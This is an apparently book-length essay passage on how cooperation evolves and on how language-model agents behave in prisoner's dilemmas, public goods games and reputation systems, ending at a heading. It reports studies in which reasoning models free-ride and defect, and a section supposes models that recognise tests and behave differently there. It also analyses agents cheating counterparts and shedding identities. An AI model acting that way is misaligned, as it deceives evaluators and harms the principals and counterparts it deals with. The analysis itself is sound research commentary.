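The supporters of repeated interaction and of group competition have usually treated their explanations as rivals. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, argue that neither works alone and that the two together do. (Fehr is one of the four researchers.)

In their model, two players each start an interaction with 1 unit. The first mover gives any part of hers to the second mover, who receives double. The second mover then gives any part of his own unit to her, and she also receives double. If both give everything, each finishes with 2, and if both give nothing, each finishes with 1. The players can help a little or a lot, as people can when they share food or look after each other's children.

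Efferson and colleagues simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each, in three scenarios:

- Under repeated interactions, people play only with a partner from their own group, usually 100 times, and groups don't compete.
- Under group competition, everyone plays once with a member of her own group and once with an outsider. Groups sometimes compete in pairs, and the winner replaces the loser with a group descended from itself.
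- In the joint scenario, groups compete in the same way, but games within the group are repeated.

They combined these scenarios with different migration rates, starting populations and other conditions, which gave 936 combinations, and ran 50 populations for each.

### How ambiguous reciprocity undoes cooperation

A player's strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer. In the main version, the rule has two parameters, which are the amount she gives after receiving nothing and the amount she gives after her partner has given everything. Her responses to amounts in between lie on a straight line between these two.

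An escalator gives more than she received whenever she can, so two escalators end up giving everything. A de-escalator gives less than she received, and two of them end up giving nothing. An ambiguous reciprocator returns more than she received when the transfer was low and less when it was high. For example, someone who answers 0 with 0.6 and 1 with 0.8 will answer 0.5 with 0.7. Two such players end up giving 0.75 each.

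Suppose everyone is an escalator who gives 0.6 when their partner gave 0, and 1 when their partner gave 1. The next table shows what happens when this ambiguous strategy appears, followed by a de-escalator who gives 30% of what their partner gave. Each player gains twice what their partner gives, minus what they give.

| Pair | Transfers settle at | Gain per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Two escalators | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
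| Ambiguous player and escalator | 0.78 and 0.91 | 1.04 and 0.65 |
| Two ambiguous players | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| De-escalator and ambiguous player | 0.19 and 0.64 | 1.09 and −0.26 |
| Two de-escalators | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The ambiguous player earns more than an escalator would against either kind of partner (1.04 rather than 1, and 0.75 rather than 0.65), so her strategy takes over. De-escalators then do better than ambiguous players for the same reason, and cooperation ends. De-escalators could have exploited the escalators directly, but their rule differs from the escalators' at both ends of the range of transfers, whereas the ambiguous rule differs only in its answer to a full transfer, so a single mutation can produce it.

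The escalators in this example are too forgiving. A partner who gives one unit less saves 1 and loses only 0.8, because they give him 0.4 less in return and each unit they give is worth 2 to him. If they gave 0.4 instead of 0.6 to a partner who gave nothing, he would get 0.6 less than if he had given the full unit. He would then lose 1.2, which is more than he saves, so the ambiguous strategy couldn't spread.

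But while everyone gives everything, escalators never receive small transfers. Selection therefore doesn't favor safe escalators over vulnerable ones, so their responses to small transfers drift at random, and the population eventually becomes vulnerable. Efferson and colleagues found this sequence in their simulations. Cooperative strategies often spread, but they never lasted when ambiguous strategies were possible. Extending relationships to 1,000 interactions made little or no difference, and cooperation stayed very low when the players received four times what their partners gave.

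When the researchers described a player's answers with only one number, which made ambiguous strategies impossible, cooperation survived under a wide range of conditions. They argue that excluding these strategies has no biological justification. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* discusses the broader problem, and its first principle is that modellers should choose an unbiased set of strategies. Adding mistakes didn't restore cooperation in Efferson's simulations, and in the simpler version it prevented cooperation from evolving within the simulated time.

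### Why the combination works

Without repeated interactions, group competition produced cooperation within groups only when three conditions all held. Migration had to be at the lower of the two rates tested (8 rather than 16 of 24 members each generation), the richer group had to be very likely to win, and people had to migrate before they played. If they migrated after playing, they took their gains to other groups just before the groups competed. A cooperative group that wins may still gain little if its next opponent is its own equally cooperative offshoot.

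In the joint scenario, cooperation often evolved when neither process could sustain it alone, including at the higher migration rate and from an entirely selfish starting population. It no longer required all three conditions at once. Differences between groups made up only about 4% to 7% of the total variation in strategies.

So little variation between groups can be enough because repetition makes defecting on one's own group barely profitable, so group competition has only a small individual gain to outweigh. In a one-shot game with doubled transfers, c/b is 1/2, so half of the variation would have to lie between groups. Among the forgiving escalators in the example above, a player who becomes ambiguous gains only 0.04, while her partner loses 0.35. The ratio of gain to loss is 1/8, and it approaches zero for escalators who are only slightly too forgiving. This comparison is a rough guide,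 since groups in the simulation compete by replacing each other.

Individuals in these simulations treated outsiders differently from members of their own group. They opened with low transfers to outsiders and then de-escalated, partly because these dealings had little effect on their success.

As in Zefferman's simulations, however, partners couldn't leave each other. A real escalator who earned 0.65 with an ambiguous partner might look for a better one, and partner choice could then explain some of the cooperation that Efferson and colleagues attribute to group competition. To give repetition its best chance of sustaining cooperation, they also left out the uncertainty about meeting again on which the error-cost argument depends.

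### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues compared these predictions with the behaviour of the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups of farmers in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The groups lived about 30 km apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Helen Bernhard, one of the researchers, had lived in the area for 15 years and spoke Tok Pisin, the language used there.

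Each player received five kina, about half of a good day's wage for a labourer, and played the game once. The players knew only which group their partner belonged to. The second mover said in advance how much she would return for each possible transfer from zero to five kina, and the experimenter doubled the transfers in both directions.

First movers gave much more to members of their own group than to outsiders. The odds that they gave more than any particular amount were about six times as high. For example, if half of them had given an outsider more than two kina, about 86% would have given a group member more than two. Second movers returned more when they had received more, whoever the partner was, but they tended to raise the level of giving with their own group and lowered it with outsiders. Of the three scenarios, only the joint one reliably predicted this combination.

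The experiment is good evidence that these people reciprocated differently with insiders and outsiders, even in a single anonymous game, but much weaker evidence about how the difference evolved. Supporters of the mismatch hypothesis also expect people to be generous to their own group, because membership suggests that they will meet again. Efferson and colleagues can count the result against that hypothesis only because repetition alone doesn't produce generosity towards anyone in their simulations, and the experiment can't independently confirm that part of their theory. Players could also have learned from everyday life how to treat neighbours and strangers, without any inherited difference. Data from two groups living today also can't show how often ancestral groups competed, or whether the more cooperative ones won.

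### Later challenges

Efferson and colleagues also cite earlier prisoner's dilemma models in which repetition alone rarely produced cooperation more than half the time once strategies became flexible. By contrast, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports simulations in which large populations under fairly strong selection cooperated almost completely across a broad range of mutation rates. Up to a point, more mutation increased cooperation by keeping the population diverse. These results bear on Efferson's argument, which depends on what happens when a population of cooperators drifts, but they would refute it only if they also held in a game where ambiguous reciprocity is possible.

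Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tried the idea on three small language models. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either as individuals, in two teams that played only each other, or in two teams whose members also played among themselves. Two of the models cooperated most in the third arrangement, including in first encounters, but the other model, Cogito, did not fit the pattern. The experiment is a loose analogy to the evolutionary theory and not a test of it, because nothing evolved and the instructions gave the models different goals in each arrangement. The second arrangement was meant to isolate group competition, but its games were also repeated.

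### Cooperation without repetition?

AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a press release about a 2026 paper by the physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel, reports that cooperation can evolve without close family ties, reputation or repeated favours, as long as individuals respond differently to different opponents. This finding seems to make most of the above unnecessary.

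The paper itself, *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), makes a narrower claim. It does not assume relatedness, population structure or explicit reciprocal arrangements, but according to its abstract, the mechanism "requires consistent opponent recognition during multiple encounters". Rutgers University, where Morozov works, likewise reports that players must remember whom they dealt with and react the same way again, and that some of the simulations used neural networks playing repeated games.

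Morozov explains the model in Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* Two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors earn nothing, while someone who defects on a cooperator earns 20 and the cooperator loses 10. This is a donation game in which helping takes 10 from the helper and gives the other player 20. In Morozov's model, an individual's probability of cooperating depends on who the opponent is, so an individual may help members of groups one and three and cheat members of group two. The older models he criticises give each individual a single probability of cooperating with everybody.

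Individuals whom many others like receive a lot of help and multiply quickly. Their descendants then mostly meet each other. The population cooperates if these descendants also like each other and collapses if they don't. Even a cooperative population eventually gives way to a new type, and the cycle starts again.

By this description, the cooperators end up helping their own kind, so relatedness may matter even though the model doesn't assume it at the start. The outcome also depends heavily on how easily cooperators can recognise a cheat. In a population where everyone helps those who look familiar, a mutant who looked the same but never helped would earn 20 in each encounter while the others earned 10. Morozov leaves such deception to future research.

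The model could explain how cooperation began among animals or microbes that can tell each other apart but can't keep track of favours. It doesn't explain why someone helps a partner she can't recognise and will never meet again, because it assumes that partners can recognise each other and will meet again.

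## How language-model agents play one-shot games

Large language models, the programs behind most AI agents, learn from human writing, but several early ones were more cooperative than people. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found this for Llama2 and GPT3.5 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, though the newer Llama3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated. Two later papers, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reported that models cooperate less when they reason before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games.

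### What reasoning does to cooperation

Li and Shirado began with a one-shot public goods game for four players, in which the experimenters doubled all contributions and divided them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Contributions fell steeply when the researchers had it work through a series of smaller questions first, to 33% of trials with 15 questions. Having it reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 57.7%.

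They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The next table shows how often each cooperated in 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | The same, with extended thinking: 96 |

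Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair of models, but by very different amounts. Claude cooperated almost every time with or without reasoning, while DeepSeek's V3 almost never cooperated. Other differences in how the four companies trained their models mattered about as much as reasoning.

The study's title alludes to the claim that people are generous on impulse and selfish when they stop to think. Larger studies of people have found little support for that claim, so the models may show a pattern that people don't have.

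Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. The researchers deliberately told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would be repeated. So the result doesn't show that a reasoning model would defect if it knew that cooperating would benefit it later.

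### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested what happens when models do know that. They used six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and a small open model, Qwen3-30B. The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1;
- a public goods game for three players, with contributions multiplied by 1.5;
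- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides at the same time whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns her price plus 2, and the other earns that same lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other by one, and this reasoning drives both down to 2.

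Every model was told to maximise its own total points. The actions had neutral labels, and a model could choose between them with any probabilities.

Tewolde and colleagues compared one-shot games with five versions that placed the same games in a larger setting. In the repeated version, the same players met again with probability δ = 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. In two reputation versions, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's last three encounters. One of the two also showed them the earlier encounters of that partner's partners.

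The other two arrangements change the game. A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player whose partner delegates earns 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on her own. If her partner doesn't delegate, delegating gives her the same result as defecting. So delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better when her partner also delegates.

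A contract attaches payments to actions and takes effect only if everyone signs. If each defector must pay the other player 2, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does. The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and then vote on them.

The next table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

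| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one-shot) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
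| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the one-shot games, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, including the two that didn't reason at length. In the 2025 studies, by contrast, mainly the reasoning models defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their ordinary models on text that reasoning models have produced.

The trust-game column makes every arrangement look better than it is. Once the first player invests, the two players earn a combined 20 points whether the second shares the returns or keeps everything. Betrayal therefore doesn't lower the average, which measures how often players invested.

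Mediators and contracts probably did best because they reduce cooperation to finding the action with the highest payoff, as in the one-shot game. The models were good at that, and a single well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. But both mediators and contracts need someone to enforce them. Two agents that meet once on the open internet can't rely on a contract unless someone can collect the payments.

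Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most. Under repetition, mediators and contracts, average payoffs rose to at least 0.99, because the models that cooperated badly died out. In the plain one-shot games, they fell to 0.02. Competition between AI agents could therefore spread cooperation or eliminate it, depending on the setting in which they compete. (The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation, where each model's results came from a changing mixture of partners.)

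### Why reputation did worst

Reputation did almost nothing in the traveller's dilemma, though in theory it should have sustained cooperation in both games, and more easily in that one. Someone who defects once in this prisoner's dilemma gains 1. If her partners then refuse her for the three rounds in which her record shows the defection, she loses 1 in each, a discounted total of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. In the traveller's dilemma, undercutting a partner gains 1, while a return to the lowest price loses 3 per round, so full information about the past could sustain cooperation at any δ above 0.25.

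The theory shows only that cooperation is one stable outcome and universal defection is another. To reach the cooperative outcome, players must start by cooperating and then interpret records in compatible ways. But in the opening round, before anyone had a record, the models other than Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

When a partner's last action was a defection, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. Those defections went on their own records, where the next partner could see them and defect in response. Image scoring has the same flaw, which can quickly destroy cooperation. Suppose 10% of players defect in the first round, and from then on everyone cooperates except with partners who have defected in the last three rounds. The share of players defecting is 19% in the third round, 52% in the fifth and 92% in the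 seventh. If the same two players kept meeting, a defection would affect only cooperation between them.

This may also explain two results that Tewolde and colleagues found puzzling. First, reputation tended to work better when players saw fewer past rounds. In the calculation, shortening the record from three rounds to two lowers defection in the seventh round from 92% to 75%, because players' refusals drop out of the record sooner. Second, reputation tended to work better when δ was lower, although a shorter future should make cooperation less attractive. With the simpler record, scores in the prisoner's dilemma were 0.54 at δ = 0.7 and 0.32 at δ = 0.9. But the researchers weighted each round by the chance of reaching it, so a lower δ gives more weight to the early rounds, before cooperation has collapsed. Even if their behaviour stayed the same, the players in the calculation would score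 about 0.70 at δ = 0.7 and 0.34 at δ = 0.9.

Better judgement of records could have prevented the collapse. The models had enough information to apply Clark and colleagues' simplest rule, which doesn't count mutual defection against a player. But nobody gave them such a rule, so each had to invent its own, with no guarantee that the others would use a similar one. The fuller record, which could help a player tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, made matters slightly worse. In the reputation condition, the models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of cases and almost never mentioned reciprocity.

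People don't necessarily do better, as Duffy and Ochs found with students who changed partners every round.

### How much the instruction explains

Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defected had solved the problem correctly. In one response, Gemini calculated its expected payoff as 2q + 1 − p, where p was its own probability of cooperating and q was the other player's. It set p to 0 because it could not change q. Hardly any responses mentioned trust or the welfare of both players.

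The one-shot score of 0.07 is therefore poor evidence that these models are selfish by disposition. Every run included the instruction, so CoopEval can't show how often the models would have cooperated without it. The score also can't be compared with the cooperation rates in Gächter and colleagues' experiments, because those participants could care about whatever they liked.

The instruction doesn't guarantee defection, either. GPT-4o received it too and still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. Some of its responses correctly identified one action as better whatever the others did, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". So some of its cooperation came from a mistake about the game rather than generosity, as did some of the human participants' cooperation.

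Smaller models follow the instruction even less reliably. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models for 100 rounds each. The prompt told them to choose only so as to maximise their total points, but to act as a human with limited ability to calculate. In one condition, it added that the opponent would change from round to round. The actual opponent had no memory, so cooperation could never be reciprocated. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round and Gemma in 88% of them. In an earlier experiment, people cooperated 28.5% of the time with changing partners and about twice as often with a fixed partner. No model's cooperation fell that much when partners changed, and two models cooperated more.

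These models are weak, and the prompt listed the cooperative option first, so a model that always picks the first option would look like a perfect cooperator. Still, the results suggest that a model can cooperate often because it hasn't worked out the game.

The instruction is less artificial for an agent acting for a principal than it would be for a person. A firm that uses a program to buy supplies may well tell it to get the best price. CoopEval is a better guide to what happens when capable agents pursue such goals single-mindedly than to how they behave when nobody has given them a goal.

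### Gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got much better results with reputation. Their agents played donation games in which no pair met twice and only the two players saw what the donor did. In one condition, the recipient then sent everyone a message about the donor, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The agents' goal was again their own long-term payoff. The table shows how often they helped when the game had no announced end.

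| Model | No gossip | Gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Without gossip, a selfish agent has no reason to help, and the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the last four in the table) never did. With gossip, helping can be in the agent's interest, and these models usually helped. When agents know which round is the last, theory predicts that selfish players will refuse in every round. The reasoning models mostly did refuse, even with gossip, while some of the other models kept helping. The reasoning models also helped more when the future mattered more to their payoff. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models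 more sensitive to incentives, not simply less cooperative. This also fits Li and Shirado's findings, since their one-shot games gave the models no selfish reason to cooperate.

The averages for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B are imprecise because results varied widely between the five runs. The games were also short. Agents that always refused ended with an image score of −4, so each had only four chances to help.

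The gossip worked fairly well even when some agents abused it. In one test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more than these two. The other agents compared what they heard with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the pair.

Talking may have worked where records of past actions in CoopEval mostly didn't because a message can include a verdict as well as a fact. If Ben tells everyone that Ann's refusal was unfair, he also tells them how to judge refusals in general. Shared verdicts are also the most powerful remedy in the mathematical models of indirect reciprocity. Another test by Zhu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced the messages with just a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed beforehand that 1 was good, and even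 then several models did worse than with full messages.

But the two studies differ in other ways that could explain part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues discounted each later round by only 1%, while a game in CoopEval had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The groups in Zhu and colleagues' study also seem to have been copies of one model, which probably judge a situation alike. CoopEval mixed six models, several of which opened by defecting. A direct comparison would use the same mixed group throughout, with records in some games and gossip in others.

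### Models as judges

Verdicts help only if they are good. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of actions in a three-player public goods game, given the reputations of everyone involved. They presented each situation to the models 50 times and gave the actions neutral labels.

Given only the basic facts, both models approved of nearly all cooperation and disapproved of nearly all defection, much like image scoring. Wei and colleagues then told them either the common features of the leading eight rules or the goal of sustaining cooperation while resisting free-riders. This made the models more willing to approve of someone who refused to contribute alongside two bad partners. They seldom approved of refusing when only one partner was bad, which is the case that matters most for keeping defectors out.

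Wei and colleagues call this overly forgiving, which is true of how it treats people who keep helping free-riders. But people who refuse to help free-riders lose their good standing, even though a stable rule requires them to refuse. Human participants made the same mistake in Milinski's experiment.

The models in CoopEval, by contrast, were quick to punish. They were mostly different models doing a different task, so the contrast may not mean much, but it suggests that a model's opinion of how others should act is a poor guide to how it will act when it has its own points to maximise. Wei and colleagues tested only models' opinions and had none of them play the game.

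### An agent built for reciprocity

Language models play these games with whatever tendencies their training gave them, but an agent can also be designed to reciprocate. In 2025, Max Kleiman-Weiner, David Rand and colleagues described one such agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, which is not a language model. It values other players' payoffs as well as its own, but only to the extent that it believes they value others' payoffs in the same way. It forms these beliefs by inferring which motives best explain the other players' observed actions.

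A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose the agent weights Ann's payoff by the probability p that she is a reciprocator too. In a donation game where the helper gives up c = 1 and the recipient gains b = 3, the agent helps her when 3p > 1, or p > 1/3. The agent starts with p = 1/2. Reciprocators help other reciprocators 95% of the time and selfish players 5% of the time, while selfish players help anyone 5% of the time.

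If the agent sees Ann refuse to help a known reciprocator, p, the probability that she is a reciprocator, falls to 5% and the agent refuses to help her. If it sees her refuse to help Dev, whom it knows to be selfish, p stays at 50%, because reciprocators and selfish players would both refuse him. Image scoring would have counted the two refusals against her equally. The agent doesn't need a separate rule for justified refusals, because it gets the right answer by considering why she refused.

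Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found in simulations that such agents reciprocated directly when games were repeated, and indirectly when each game was played once in view of others. They could do this even when every game was different, and they outcompeted fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat over a wide range of conditions. The approach depends on the agent knowing roughly what motives others might have. A player who behaves like a reciprocator until the stakes are high would deceive the agent, much like Frank's pretenders.

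### From toy games to deployed agents

One objection to all these experiments is that they say little about agents doing real work. A purchasing agent deals with long documents, company policies and legal duties, and it rarely sees a table of payoffs. Points mean nothing to a model except what the prompt makes of them. Small changes to the set-up can also matter. In preliminary trials, Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated more when it had more resources to give. (People are sensitive to such details as well, as the "Community Game" experiment showed.)

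Language models have also been trained on text about these games. The Gemini response with the formula identified the problem as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma", although the prompt did not use that name. A model that recognises the game may give the textbook answer, which tells us little about how it would behave in an unfamiliar negotiation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity is one reason their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Zhu and colleagues used a somewhat more realistic setting, a simulated market in which sellers could supply good or poor products, and gossip improved the outcome there too.

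These results may also not hold for newer models. The newest in these studies are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 played CoopEval's one-shot games very differently, so the next generation may play them differently again. Comparisons within a study, such as those between contracts and reputation, are more likely than any particular rate of cooperation to hold for newer models, though they could also change if models learn to read records better.

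A more basic difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluators must allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically about it. Knowing they were in a study also changed how people behaved at the Las Vegas bus stops. An experimenter who had seen only the people who knew would have badly overestimated how readily people share casino chips.

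Suppose a model would cooperate in 40% of real encounters, but recognises half of all tests and always cooperates in those. It will cooperate in 70% of tests. Tests could also understate cooperation. A model that treats a payoff table as an exam question may defect because that is the expected answer, but deal fairly with a real customer.

Audience anonymity is therefore hard to create for a model. Telling it that nobody is watching doesn't help if there is reason to doubt this. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, or check whether behaviour changes when they add or remove signs of a test. The most direct evidence would come from records of how agents behave in their actual dealings.

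## Identity, records and incentives for AI agents with many counterparts

AI agents have begun to pay one another for services, and many of these dealings are one-off. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 66 million payments that agents made over 157 days through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for online services without a human completing the purchase. About half of the buyer-provider pairs they analysed had only one payment between them. The sums are still tiny, with a median payment of one cent and a total of $6.1 million.

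Reputation can keep such strangers honest under four conditions. A cheat must be unable to shed the identity it cheated under. News of what it did must reach those who deal with it next. The business it would lose must be worth more than what it gains by cheating. The loss must fall on whoever decides how the agent behaves. A market trader usually meets all four conditions, because people recognise her, her neighbours talk, she lives off her stall, and she decides whether to cheat. With AI agents, some of these conditions can hold while others fail.

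### Whose reputation is it?

An AI agent's record could belong to the model, which many firms use, or to one running copy of that model. It could also belong to the account the copy trades under, or to the principal that instructs the copy.

A model's record is informative about each of its copies, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. Suppose Ben thinks a model is equally likely to keep 99% of its agreements or only 80%. If he learns that 20 different copies have each kept an agreement, he can be almost 99% sure that the model is the reliable kind. He then has some reason to trust a copy with no history, provided it can prove which model it runs. But a firm can instruct its copy to take whatever it can get, and Ben can't learn whether it has done so from the records of the other 20 copies.

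A shared record is also a weak deterrent. Suppose news of one fraud destroys future business worth 100. If the record covers only the firm that cheated, that firm loses all 100. If it covers a model that 1,000 firms use equally, the guilty firm loses 0.1 and the others lose the rest. A model's reputation therefore mainly pressures the developer, who can retrain the model, while a principal's reputation pressures the firm that writes the instructions.

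Many agents also start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so a counterpart that cheated one yesterday can try the same trick today. The principal can fix this fairly easily by keeping a log and giving the agent the relevant entries. But a log doesn't give the agent a reason to care about the future. A copy that stops running when the session ends loses nothing if customers stay away next week. The principal bears that loss, so the agent will protect future business only if its instructions or training make it do so. An agent whose only instruction is to get the lowest price today may cheat a supplier even when doing so would hurt the principal.

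Conversely, a principal may profit from an agent's dishonesty and blame the software when someone notices. If counterparts accept the excuse and punish only the agent's account, the principal can open another.

### What a new identity costs

Whitewashing means dropping a bad record and returning under a new name. To see how much it weakens reputation, suppose an agent in good standing earns v per period, and profit one period later is worth δ times as much as profit now. If the agent cheats, it gains an extra G, then pays F for a new identity and earns no profit for L periods before anyone trusts it again.

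An honest agent's earnings from the next period onwards are worth v/(1 − δ) at that point. A cheat's are worth δᴸv/(1 − δ), because they start L periods later, and it has also paid F. Since all of this lies one period ahead, honesty is at least as good as cheating if

G ≤ δ[F + v(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ)].

The table shows the largest gain that an honest agent would turn down when v = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| Periods without profit (L) | Cost of a new identity (F) | Largest gain refused |
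|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Return is impossible | | 9 |

If agents can freely take new identities and newcomers are fully trusted at once, reputation does not deter cheating. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that people could still cooperate if newcomers had to "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment for a while. This also harms honest newcomers. In the second row of the table, the five empty periods reduce the value of an honest newcomer's whole future by 4.1, from 10 to 5.9. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation in a large population where people can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes.

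An entry fee would let newcomers start trading immediately, but it would keep out honest agents with modest prospects. An agent that expects to earn 0.3 per period has future earnings worth 3 and won't pay 4.1 to enter. Friedman and Resnick also considered free pseudonyms that nobody can replace, which would avoid both problems if some authority could ensure that each person got only one.

Waiting periods may work worse against software than against people. A principal can register 50 identities today and leave 49 of them idle. If newcomers earn trust merely by getting older, the spares will be ready by the time the first one cheats, and the principal will hardly have to wait. Dues therefore have to be something the principal can't provide 50 times for free, such as money or useful work.

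### When a good name is worth cashing in

The gain from cheating was fixed in that example. In practice, clients entrust more money to an agent with a better record, so it has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this. An agent's record has a score and a maturity, which measures how much evidence supports the score, and the agent gets more business as either rises. In each period, the agent either serves its clients honestly, choosing how much effort to put in, or takes their money and starts again from a poor position.

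This can go wrong with their baseline numbers. An agent handling an amount V earns 6% of it in fees each period, or can take 70% of it once. At δ = 0.9, a permanent stream of fees is worth 0.06V/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6V, which is less than 0.7V. The only deterrent is the fixed cost of starting again, which is 0.05 when the largest possible volume is 1. If we assume for simplicity that reputations hardly change from one period to the next, an agent stays honest while it handles less than about 45% of the largest volume and cheats if it handles more, so the agents with the best records cheat. At δ = 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2V, and the same agent stays honest at every volume.

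One remedy is a stake, money that the agent deposits and forfeits if it cheats. With δ = 0.9 as before, a stake of 20% of the volume costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period because it can't invest the money elsewhere. Cheating now brings 0.5V, while honest business is worth 0.54V, so honesty is more profitable at every volume. However, Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents put less effort into quality when the stake is higher, since extra business earns them less.

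They also compared an agent that must start afresh under a new name after cheating with one that keeps its old name and a damaged score. The second usually has more reason to cheat, because it keeps part of its reputation. If one serious fraud hardly damages a long good record, keeping the old name can therefore encourage cheating more than whitewashing does.

### Do many counterparts help?

Whether an agent with thousands of customers has far more to lose than a shopkeeper depends on how its dealings are connected. Suppose an agent has 1,000 customers, earns 1 per period from each, and could gain 20 by cheating any one of them. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, each customer's future business is worth 9.

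- If the customers don't share records, the agent risks 9 to gain 20 from each of them, so it cheats them all.
- If they share records, and the news spreads before the agent can cheat a second customer, it risks 9,000 to gain 20.
- If it can cheat everybody at the same moment, it gains 20,000 and loses 9,000.

In the last case the number of customers cancels out, just as it does when two players link identical games. The break-even point is 450 customers, so if the agent can cheat more than that before the news spreads, a shared record won't stop it. A human trader has to serve customers more or less one at a time, but a program can deal with all of them in the same second, so delays in spreading the news that hardly matter in a village could matter a great deal with AI agents.

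Having many counterparts does help in two other ways. Clients arrive more often, so less time passes between payments and the discount factor δ is closer to 1, as Gatta and colleagues point out. Fraud is also harder to conceal. If only one victim in 20 reports it, an agent that cheats one customer will probably get away with it, but an agent that cheats 50 has a 92% chance of being reported at least once.

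Those reports help only if whoever reads them interprets them sensibly, and in CoopEval the models mostly failed to cooperate even when given accurate records.

Holding payments back until the work is done would shrink the gain from cheating. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for agents, holds the client's money until an evaluator decides whether the provider gets it. But Ramji and colleagues object that evaluators' fees and minimum amounts, such as one dollar, are far too high for payments of a cent.

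### The first public registries

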